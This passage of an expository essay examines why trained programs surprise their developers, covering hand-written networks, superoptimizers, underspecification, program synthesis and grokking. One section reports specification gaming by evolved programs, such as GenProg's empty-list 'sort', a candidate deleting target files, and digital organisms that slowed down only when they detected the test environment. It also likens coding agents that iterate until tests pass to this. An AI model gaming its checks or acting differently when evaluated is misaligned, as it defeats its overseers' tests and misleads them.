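One version of the network fails on weekdays because the training data never affects some of its first-layer weights. This version has a separate input for each possible century digit, and some of these inputs are 0 for every training date. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights on those inputs keep their random starting values, apart from any shrinkage that the optimizer applies regardless of the data. More dates from 1900 to 2099 would not change that. A version that takes the century as a single number avoids this problem, since that input is active throughout training,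 but it did no better, with 0.6 to 2.9 percent right.

A second result explains why a different input format may not help. Suppose two functions *f* and *g* agree on all inputs from 0 to *a*, and that beyond some point *K* > *a* the slope of *g* is greater by Δ. Examples from 0 to *a* are the same for both, so a learner that always treats the same data in the same way returns the same function *h* in either case. At an input *x* beyond *K*, the two functions are Δ(*x* − *K*) apart, so *h* must miss at least one of them by half that distance or more:

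max( |*h*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)|, |*h*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ) ≥ ½ Δ(*x* − *K*)

For example, two tax schedules might agree up to $500,000, with one charging ten percentage points more above $600,000. At an income of $1 million they differ by $40,000, so the learner's answer must be off by at least $20,000 for one of them. The proof doesn't depend on networks or gradients, and it would apply equally to a person with the same examples.

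The Luhn checksum on card numbers is hard for another reason. Among random card numbers, knowing any 15 of the 16 digits still leaves a one-in-ten chance that the number is valid, so the optimizer has no partial pattern to start from. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that across a large family of similar checksums the gradients are almost identical, so they carry very little information about which checksum produced the labels. The theorem is consistent with the failure on the Luhn checksum but doesn't imply it, because it concerns the whole family and not each checksum in it. They have no theorem for the Roman numerals or the mazes.

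A network that fails to learn a rule may only need more training. The researchers had believed that gradient descent could not find the Sudoku rule, and after 8,000 training steps the best setting scored only 60 percent. After 30,000 steps every run scored 100 percent, and they withdrew the claim.

The researchers had also written down their predictions before each experiment, as Ronald and colleagues recommend, which gives a rough measure of surprise. Eight listed predictions about where written networks would start to fail were all correct, although two gave only a range. Of fifteen predictions about the trained networks, ten were correct, one was partly correct and four were wrong. The numbers are small, and the predictions were not equally difficult, but this was largely because the researchers could calculate a written network's breaking point from its weights and could not do the same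 for the outcome of a training run.

The comparison is uneven, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, because the language model had the specification while the optimizer had only examples. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) has the same limitation in its tests on 20 unpublished computer games. When a language model read a game's source code and set the weights of a fixed network, that network solved new levels in 56 percent of attempts. Networks trained on the known levels did so in at most 11 percent. When Lehmann changed the shapes and colors on the known levels but kept the rules the same, the trained networks' success rates fell by 34 to 79 percentage points, while those of the networks written by the language model fell by at most 8. The trained networks relied on appearances because nothing in their examples penalized it, whereas the language model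 could tell from the source code that colors don't matter. These experiments therefore can't fully separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of having less information.

### Source code that an optimizer found

An optimizer with full information can produce source code. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that takes a piece of machine code and looks for the shortest code that does the same thing. It generates every instruction, then every sequence of two, then three, and so on, testing each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs. Most wrong candidates fail immediately, so the program could test 50,000 a second.

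One target was the function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A compiler needed nine instructions, and clever programmers could manage with six. The superoptimizer found four. They use two storage locations, A (which holds the number) and B, and the *carry*, a single bit that records whether the last operation overflowed:

1. Add A to itself. This pushes the sign into the carry, which is now 1 if the number was negative.
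2. Subtract B and the carry from B. Whatever B held, it is now −1 for a negative number and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate A, taking the carry into account. The carry is now 1 unless the original number was zero.
4. Add B and the carry to B. This gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive one.

Massalin calls such programs "startling", and an ordinary programmer would probably have used comparisons and jumps. But only the method is startling, because the original code defines the right output for every input, so the shorter version can't do anything unrequested. Later superoptimizers could handle longer programs. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) replaced exhaustive search with a random walk that scores candidates on correctness and speed. In some cases, the resulting programs outperformed assembly code that experts had written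 by hand.

The situation is different when the optimizer has only an incomplete specification. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and circuits. To evolve them, a computer randomly changes a population of candidates, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. One such system, GenProg, repairs faulty source code and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

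Other experiments scored programs by how closely their output matched target files. One candidate deleted the target files, after which the scoring code gave it and its competitors full marks. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. All of these are cases of *specification gaming*, scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its intention.

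Charles Ofria wanted to study mutation in small self-copying programs without letting them copy faster, so after every mutation he measured the new program's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then randomized the inputs, but programs appeared that did the tasks that raised their speed only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

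Some of the surprises were welcome. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, which forwards a selected input signal. The solution seemed to have too few rules to work, but it was right in every possible case because it used the order in which the software evaluated the rules. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two frequencies apart. The circuit relied on quirks of that particular chip, and it performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit. It was very hard to understand, even though it was hardware with no neural network in it.

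Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of the 90 stories that researchers sent in, so the collection doesn't show how often evolved programs surprise people. It does show that an optimizer can give ordinary code behaviors that nobody asked for.

### Where does AI-written code belong?

Language models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. This code doesn't fit neatly into the table. A trained program chose its lines one after another, as a human programmer would, and the people who asked for the code may never read it.

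The networks in *Spec2Weights* are useful evidence because a language model wrote them in Python. The rules forbade fitting, searching and running the network, so the model had to work out each weight from the specification, and the results resemble careful human work. They also show the model's habits: it chose much the same construction in all ten sessions on new checksums, and the wrong constant in the weekday network came from its memory. Neither is the kind of hidden ability that people find in language models themselves.

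A model's explanation of its work can also be accurate. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a network that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written to play the video game Breakout. Two language models, working separately, translated the weights back into Python without running the network. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both agreed with the design that Astra had described: predict where the ball will land, move the paddle there and ignore the bricks. (The ability to write weights may itself be an unrequested competence, since Goworek and colleagues know of nobody who set out to train it.)

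How to classify AI-written code therefore depends on how the model produced it. Code that a model derives from a specification is close to hand-written code. A coding agent may instead write a version, run the tests and revise until they pass. A few rounds of this are much like a programmer's debugging. But if the agent tries thousands of versions and keeps whichever scores best, the process is closer to GenProg with better candidates, and gaps in the tests matter just as much as they do in GenProg.

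### What the network contributes

In these examples, the surprise seems to come more from the optimizer than from the network, at least when the specification is incomplete. Networks with hand-written weights had the same kinds of defects as other hand-written code, and optimizers produced behavior nobody had requested even in programs that contained no network. When the specification was complete, as in Massalin's work, the optimizer found unexpected methods, but the resulting programs behaved as expected.

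The form of the program still affects how easily people can understand a surprise once they have found it. Researchers could read GenProg's programs to see what they were doing. Weights are harder to read, though largely because of how optimizers set them. Astra's Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486, whereas a trained one uses nearly all of its weights.

A program's form also limits what an optimizer can build. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, and Massalin's search took several hours to find 12-instruction programs. Gradient descent can set billions of weights because it can calculate which way to move each one. So even if networks aren't surprising in themselves, they let optimizers produce programs large enough to have abilities worth discovering.

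All the written networks here perform small tasks, mostly ones with exact rules, so there is no written version yet to compare with the trained programs that surprise their developers most. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without seeing any images. Its attempts got 50 percent right on average. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82 percent, and a trained network of the same architecture got 97 percent. Nobody has a short set of rules for recognizing a handwritten 9, and language is probably harder still. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that language models can write small control networks from scratch, but lack the precision to repair or compress large language models without serious damage. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language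 model with their method.

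## Why does an incomplete specification leave room for unintended programs?

The tests that accepted GenProg's program, which returned an empty list, would also have accepted a correct sorting program. The developers wanted the correct one, but they had not specified that anywhere the search could use it.

### Preconditions, postconditions and refinement

Formally, a specification is a set of pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *y* is an acceptable output for the input *x*. People usually write it in two parts, in a style that goes back to a 1969 paper by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. The *precondition* *P*(*x*) defines which inputs the program must handle, and the *postcondition* *Q*(*x*, *y*) defines what must be true of the output. A program *f* satisfies the specification if, for every *x* that meets *P*, it eventually stops and *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true.

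For the weekday function, the precondition is that *x* is a valid date, and the postcondition is that *y* is its day of the week. The function also returns a day for 31 February, but the precondition excludes that input, so any answer is acceptable.

A program can meet its specification while doing anything at all on inputs outside the precondition, and on other inputs it can return any output that the postcondition allows. For example, the precondition for bubble sort assumes that comparisons are correct, so the specification doesn't cover the algorithm's tolerance of faulty ones. A specification that only relates inputs to outputs also leaves out everything else a program does, such as how long it takes or which files it deletes.

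Programmers close these gaps by *refinement*. One specification refines another if it covers at least the same inputs and, on those inputs, allows only outputs that the other allows. Any program that satisfies the refined version also satisfies the original, but the reverse need not hold. A finished program is an extreme refinement, with exactly one output for each input. A programmer settles the remaining choices by thinking about what the program is for, whereas in an automatic search those choices depend on the order in which the search tries candidates or on how it scores them.

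### How to specify sorting

Suppose the precondition is that the input is a list of numbers. The table adds requirements on the output one at a time, each with a program that meets all the requirements so far. The example input is 3, 1, 1, 2.

| Requirement added | A program that meets all of them so far | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| It is as long as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
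| Every number in it occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest number | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number in the input occurs in it | List each number once, then pad with the largest | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Each number occurs as often as in the input | Sort the list | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

The last requirement makes the output a *permutation* of the input, and it implies the three before it. Together with the requirement that the output be in order, it leaves exactly one acceptable output for every list.

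Even this specification leaves some things open. It doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every order of the list until it finds a sorted one is correct, but a deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. If a program sorts people by age, two people of the same age can come out in either order. Some sorting routines keep them in their original order, and users may come to rely on this even though the specification doesn't require it.

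A programmer asked to sort a list is unlikely to write any of the first four programs, because everyone knows that the user wants to keep the list. This is so obvious that people forget to write it down.

### Searching for a program that fits

*Program synthesis* is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. In the classical form Chaudhuri describes in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, the specification is a logical formula and the program is written in a small language designed for one kind of task. Some systems build candidate programs from short to long, some vary them at random, and others turn the problem into constraints for a general-purpose solver.

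*Counterexample-guided synthesis* uses a generator to propose programs that are right on a short list of inputs, and a checker to look for an input where the proposed program violates the specification. For example, if the task is to return the larger of two numbers *x* and *y*, the specification requires an output that is at least *x*, at least *y*, and equal to one of them.

1. The list starts with the input (2, 5). The generator proposes "return *y*", which gives 5.
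2. The checker finds that (3, 1) gives 1, which is less than 3. This input goes on the list.
3. The generator proposes "return *x* if *x* is above 2, otherwise *y*", which is right on both inputs.
4. The checker finds that (3, 7) gives 3, and adds it to the list.
5. The generator proposes "return *x* if *x* is above *y*, otherwise *y*". The checker proves that no counterexample exists, and the search ends.

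A few inputs are enough here because the checker has the complete specification. If the specification of sorting required only that the output be in order, the checker would accept a program that always returns an empty list as soon as the generator produced it.

Most people who need a small program can't write a logical specification. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied help forums for Microsoft Excel and found that users most often described what they wanted through examples. One user needed to extract codes such as 865-000-0000 from messy lines of text and sent an expert some examples, all in the same format. The expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first closing square bracket, but failed on a line without a bracket. The second found the first hyphen and took three characters before it and eight after,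 but failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third searched for any three characters, a hyphen, three more characters, a hyphen and four more characters, and the user was satisfied.

So people also write unintended programs when they have only a few examples. The expert wanted to help but guessed wrong twice, and even the final program was one of several possibilities. Gulwani points out that the expert could have required digits instead of arbitrary characters, or required every code to start with 865, and the user might never have seen a difference on the data in the spreadsheet.

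Gulwani's system did the expert's job automatically. It finds all the programs in its language that fit the examples, and it can query the user about an input for which their outputs differ. It typically needed one to four rounds of interaction. The technique became FlashFill, an Excel feature that fills in a column after the user types an example or two.

### Choosing among the candidates

Many different programs can fit a single example. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user with a column of names who typed "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". FlashFill found more than ten million programs that produce this output. The "r" in "Mr." could be a constant, or it could be the last letter of the name. A program that used the last letter would turn "Simon" in the next row into "Mn. Simon".

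Treating short pieces as constants would fix this but fails on other tasks. Another user typed "M.Sipser" next to "Mark Sipser", where the "M" has to come from the name. Ranking simpler programs higher also worked poorly. With a hand-made ranking of this kind, FlashFill needed an average of 4.17 examples per task.

Singh and Gulwani replaced it with a ranking learned from tasks whose intended results they knew. The ranking scores each candidate program on features such as the length of a piece of text and how often people use a given pattern. They used gradient descent to adjust the importance of each feature until some correct program ranked above all the incorrect ones. The average number of examples needed fell to 1.48, and one example was enough for 74 percent of more than 175 tasks.

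The user's example was no more informative than before. The improvement came from the ranking, which added information about what other users had wanted. A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one program that fits the examples to another, or in Chaudhuri's words "a preference order among hypotheses". FlashFill's designers could inspect and change its inductive bias.

### Counting what examples leave open

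A function that takes three bits and returns one bit has 2³ = 8 possible inputs, and each can have either output, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Each example fixes the output for one new input and halves the number of candidates. After five examples, 2³ = 8 functions remain, so choosing one requires a preference that the examples don't supply.

Suppose the intended function is a majority vote on three bits, which returns 1 if at least two of them are 1. The five examples are 000, 001, 010 and 100, which all give 0, and 111, which gives 1. Majority fits them, but so does a function that returns 1 only if all three bits are 1. Eight functions fit the examples in total, and on each of the three unseen inputs, four of them return 1 and four return 0, so the examples alone give no reason to prefer either answer.

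Larger problems can leave more functions that fit the examples, even when the examples cover a much larger share of the inputs. With ten input bits there are 1,024 inputs. If the examples fix the output for 1,000 of them, almost 98 percent, then 2²⁴ functions still fit, or about 16.8 million. If a developer checks 12 of the remaining 24 inputs and finds them all correct, 4,096 functions still fit.

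In training, the examples serve as the specification, and many functions can fit them, although a particular architecture may not be able to represent them all. The weekday network's training examples left 7^7,000 possible ways to assign days to the 7,000 held-back dates, a number with 5,916 digits, and the network came close to the one correct assignment. Its inductive bias evidently suited those dates, but not dates in other centuries.

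### Networks that are equal on the test and different elsewhere

Developers normally judge a trained network on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that many different programs can do equally well on such a test. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many such programs.

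The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. It has two unknowns, the rate *β* at which infected people pass on the disease and the average number of days *D* they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so the case counts determine only this difference. For example, *β* = 0.5 with *D* = 5 and *β* = 0.35 with *D* = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, but about 23 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 58 percent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of *D*. Some pairs of values that fitted the early data equally well gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

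They then trained 50 networks to recognize objects in photographs, using the same architecture and data for each. The networks differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. On ordinary test images, the networks performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do on pixelated ones compared with the other networks.

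Language models varied in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed about equally well with human judgments, but they differed in how strongly they linked professions with gender, for instance by rating "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

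The evidence from medicine was more mixed. Ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten networks for skin conditions seemed to differ in accuracy across skin types, but only one of the differences was hard to explain by small samples. D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

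In these failures, an underspecified procedure can produce the intended program or a bad one from the same data, and the usual test doesn't distinguish them. A developer who knows one network well may therefore be surprised by its retrained replacement. Other failures occur because the training data reward the wrong thing. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict the diagnosis in its data, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse, and retraining with another seed would probably not have helped.

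Later results are more mixed. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, found that results varied only a little more between runs on the changed data than on ordinary data. Leaving out two data sets with small test groups, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 points on the changed data and 2.0 on ordinary data. The paper suggests this may be because *WILDS* provides training data from several sources and a separate set of changed data for choosing between models. Both let the developer specify more of what they want. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on changed data too, often along a nearly straight line, though with clear exceptions. It reports no clear contradiction with D'Amour and colleagues, who also found a closer relationship for some changes than for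 others.

More recent experiments with small networks have identified the competing programs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training example. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. The researchers excluded from the training data every string that satisfied only the counting rule, such as "())(".

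Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. On strings where the rules disagree, most networks fell into distinct groups, one following the counting rule and another the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could follow either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed.

A smaller group of networks followed neither, and accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would have misclassified half of the invalid strings in training. The networks passed the test, so they can't have been using it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they had seen. A developer who looked only at familiar strings would not have detected it.

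The same split appears in arithmetic. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of random seeds to train transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, one group of runs mostly succeeded and another mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose with network size.

Size may reduce the role of chance in language models too. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training after an earlier divergence, while smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words (such as "the" and "of") than on rarer words and those that carry most of the content. But agreement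 between runs doesn't show that they learned what the developer wanted, since they could all share the same unintended preference.

### Unintended rules that fit

The networks in these experiments were mostly small, but large language models face a similar choice when they have to work out a rule from a few examples in a prompt. *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. Every puzzle is based on a simple concept, such as inside and outside or top and bottom. Models had to return the new grid and state the rule in words, and the researchers judged by hand whether the rule fitted the demonstrations and whether it was the intended one.

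OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, received the grids as text, with a number for each color, and could run Python code. Across the three models, about 29 percent of the rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended.

One puzzle required the solver to extract an object from a patterned background, but o3 looked for the one color absent from both the first row and the first column. In another puzzle, o3 chose a color because its code number was the highest. To find the bottom shape in a stack, Claude chose the color that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. All of these rules fit the demonstrations, just as the program that produces "Mn. Simon" fits the example "Mr. Roger".

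Unintended rules that fitted the demonstrations often still gave the right answer. Among correct grids, they accounted for 21 percent of o3's rules, 20 percent of Gemini's and about 10 percent of Claude's. For people the figure was 4 percent, excluding the roughly one in five whose rule was missing or unclear. When o3 got the grid wrong, 52 percent of its rules were unintended ones that fitted every demonstration but failed on the new grid.

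The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because they saw pictures and so couldn't base a rule on code numbers. A model's stated rule may also differ from how it found the answer, although o3's rules matched its own grids 98 percent of the time. Still, people seem to arrive at the intended rule partly because, like the puzzle designers, they see the grids as collections of objects.

A model that noticed the ambiguity could ask the user what was meant, as Gulwani's system does when its candidate programs disagree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested whether disagreement also reveals gaps in programming tasks described in words. The researchers removed information from the descriptions and had language models write ten programs for each. On one set of tasks, all ten programs behaved identically in 50 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the version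 of the tasks. The models often missed the intended reading, and when all ten programs were wrong in the same way, comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

*SILICA* (2026) tests more directly whether models can identify when the evidence supports more than one answer. It gives them translations from an invented language that fit two different dictionaries, so a word could mean either "see" or "help", and the correct response is that the meaning can't be determined from the evidence. Two of the models tested stayed at chance even when they could write out intermediate steps. A much larger reasoning model improved when it could reason visibly, but did not solve the task.

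### Writing the missing specification

Developers can sometimes make a specification more complete. Epidemiologists, for example, can measure how long patients stay infectious, a value that early case counts leave undetermined. Testing an image network on pixelated photographs adds the requirement that pixelation should not change the answer. But developers can add only the requirements they think of, and nobody has a complete list of requirements for recognizing a cat.

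This difficulty also distorts the comparison between hand-written and trained programs. People train networks mostly for tasks they cannot specify, because they usually write the program themselves when they can state the rule exactly. Trained programs would therefore surprise their developers more often even if training itself added no surprises.

The weekday experiment doesn't remove this problem, since the optimizer had only examples to work from. A better comparison would use a vague task for which people have both written and trained programs. Video streaming comes close. A controller chooses the quality of each few seconds of video to keep the picture sharp without stalling playback, and it is hard to call any single choice incorrect. Engineers have long used hand-written rules for this. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024)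 reports that a trained controller called Pensieve systematically avoided two of the available quality levels, and that performance improved when researchers brought them back. Aurora, a network trained to set the rate at which a computer sends data, sometimes slowed to its minimum rate on an excellent connection. These cases suggest that training adds surprises of its own, but they don't establish how often it does, because nobody has searched the hand-written controllers for oddities in the same way.

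Chaudhary and colleagues try to recover a specification from the older, hand-written algorithms. Their method, SpecTRA, records what several of these algorithms did in various situations and keeps the situations in which they all avoided at least one particular choice. It groups similar situations by giving a range for each input, such as the amount of video already downloaded. These ranges form a precondition, and the postcondition allows any choice that at least one algorithm made in that group. SpecTRA keeps the ranges as narrow as it can while still covering most of the recorded situations. The resulting specifications exposed previously unknown weaknesses in trained networks.

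Chaudhary and colleagues offer them as "guidance rather than strict requirements", because developers train a network to do better than the old algorithms. The network should copy only some of those algorithms' behavior, and working out which parts to copy again requires someone who knows what the system is for.

For the many tasks that have no older algorithm to learn from, *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) derives specifications from labeled data. A decision tree repeatedly splits the inputs into ranges with similar outputs, and each final range becomes a precondition with its own permitted outputs. These specifications scored up to 53 percent higher than expert-written ones on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage.

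*AutoSpec* also provides a statistical guarantee. With *N* randomly drawn examples and a permitted failure probability *δ*, the true accuracy of a specification is below the measured accuracy by at most

√( ln(1/*δ*) / (2*N*) )

For 50,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05, the margin of error is about 0.55 percentage points, so a measured 97 percent implies, with 95 percent confidence, a true figure of at least about 96.45 percent.

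The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts every input outside a specification's range as a success. A specification that covers 1 percent of inputs and is wrong about all of them therefore has an accuracy of 99 percent. This matters because unexpected behavior is most likely to go unnoticed in rare situations. The formula also assumes that the specification was fixed before anyone looked at the data, but *AutoSpec* builds the specification from the same examples it uses to measure accuracy.

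Jin and colleagues compare the procedure to training a model that generalizes from samples. A specification derived this way can expose a network that departs from the pattern in the data, but it has no independent information about inputs the data don't cover, where the decision tree extends the pattern according to its own inductive bias.

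## What decides which of the fitting programs training finds?

When several functions fit the examples, something else must determine which one training returns. FlashFill used a ranking that its designers could read and edit. Nobody writes such a ranking for a neural network. Its inductive bias results from the architecture, the starting weights, the update rule, any penalty on large weights and the length of training together, none of which explicitly ranks programs.

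The bias is nonetheless strong. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks fitted nearly all the labels. The labels had nothing to do with the pictures, so the networks could only have memorized them. The same kind of network, trained in the same way on the correct labels, did well on new photographs. It could have memorized those labels too, so its capacity doesn't explain why training found a more useful program. A natural guess is that training favors simple programs when simple ones fit.

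### The ideal of the shortest program

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff made this guess precise in the 1960s for an ideal learner that predicts the next item in a sequence. In *Solomonoff induction*, the learner considers every program that a given general-purpose computer can run. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The learner discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far, then predicts the next item by combining the predictions of the rest according to their weights. A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight.

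The method comes with a guarantee that doesn't require the world to be simple. Let the programs output probabilities, and suppose that one of them, ℓ bits long, gives the whole sequence probability *P*. The weighted vote includes this program, so the vote's own probability *M* for the sequence is at least 2^−ℓ · *P*. Taking logarithms gives

−ln *M* ≤ −ln *P* + ℓ · ln 2

The left side is the learner's total cross-entropy loss. It therefore exceeds the total loss of a 1,000-bit program by at most 693 nats, however long the sequence gets.

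No computer can carry this out. The learner has to know what each program outputs to discard the wrong ones, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can tell which, because the halting problem is undecidable. A time limit on each program avoids this problem, but the learner would still have about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits to try.

Preferring short programs also wouldn't remove surprises. A program's length depends on the programming language. A translator of fixed length limits how much the lengths can differ between two languages, but when there are few examples, that difference can change which fitting program is shortest. More importantly, the shortest program that fits may not be the intended one. GenProg's program that returned an empty list was shorter than any sorting program, so Solomonoff's learner would have favored it on the same tests.

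### A network that memorizes first

Modular addition is a good task for finding out what real training favors. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30 percent of these pairs and tested it on the rest.

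The network soon got every training sum right but failed on nearly all the sums it had not seen. Nothing seemed to change for thousands more steps. Then, around step 10,000, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to almost 100 percent, although the training data had not changed. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues found that the final network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds them by adding angles. It does this on five circles at once, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next turns through *k*/113 of a full circle, an angle of *w* = 2π*k*/113.

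1. The first layer turns the inputs *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The middle layers combine them with a school formula, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*, and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer *c*, the last layer computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and adds up the results for the five frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

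If *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. For 100 + 20, with all frequencies counting equally, three of the possible answers score as follows:

| Frequency | Answer 7 | Answer 8 | Answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
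| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 alone barely distinguishes 7 from 15, because eight steps on that circle make very nearly a full turn. The other frequencies rule out 15.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of these cosines reproduces 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 percent. Few programmers would add whole numbers with trigonometry, and nobody asked for it. Only the method is surprising, though, because the network does exactly what its developers wanted.

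### Why the memorized answers disappeared

The accuracy jumped suddenly after a gradual change inside the network. Nanda and colleagues tested saved copies of the network from earlier in training, measuring how well each copy did with only the five frequencies and how much worse it did on the training sums without them. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized and did not use these frequencies. The trigonometric circuit formed gradually between steps 1,400 and 9,400, but accuracy on unseen sums stayed low because the memorized answers still interfered. Those answers faded over the next few thousand steps, and only then did the test score jump.

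The cause appears to be *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight at each step. In this experiment the shrinkage was 0.1 percent per step, so a weight that did nothing to lower the loss would halve about every 700 steps. The trigonometric circuit fits the training sums with smaller weights than the memorized answers need, so weight decay favors it once both are present. Without weight decay or some similar penalty, the networks never made the jump.

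This explanation has passed a more demanding test. Memorizing becomes less efficient with each additional example, while the trigonometric circuit stays equally efficient, so memorizing should be more efficient below some number of examples. A network that has already generalized should then go back to memorizing if its training continues on a small enough part of the data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this account predicted such "ungrokking" and that experiments in 2023 confirmed it. It also reports that changing the size of the starting weights can produce or prevent grokking.

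The jump at step 10,000 would have surprised a developer who watched only the test score, but not one who tracked the five frequencies. However, Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to track only because they had reverse-engineered the finished network, and they concede having no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The same task also lets researchers test whether the data and architecture determine the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers to add modulo 59 and reported that some used the method above, which they named the Clock, while others used one they called the Pizza.

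Both methods put the numbers on circles. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. The Pizza finds the point halfway between the two numbers and uses its direction from the center. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4, and both halfway points lie toward the 2. For 10 + 6, which also comes to 4, the halfway point lies toward the 8, directly opposite the 2 on the same line through the center. Each answer has its own line, and the region nearest to a line looks like a pair of pizza slices.

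The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. In general, the Pizza's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. This factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 12 and 4, and 0 for opposite numbers. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to a single circle, it got 33 percent of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91 percent.

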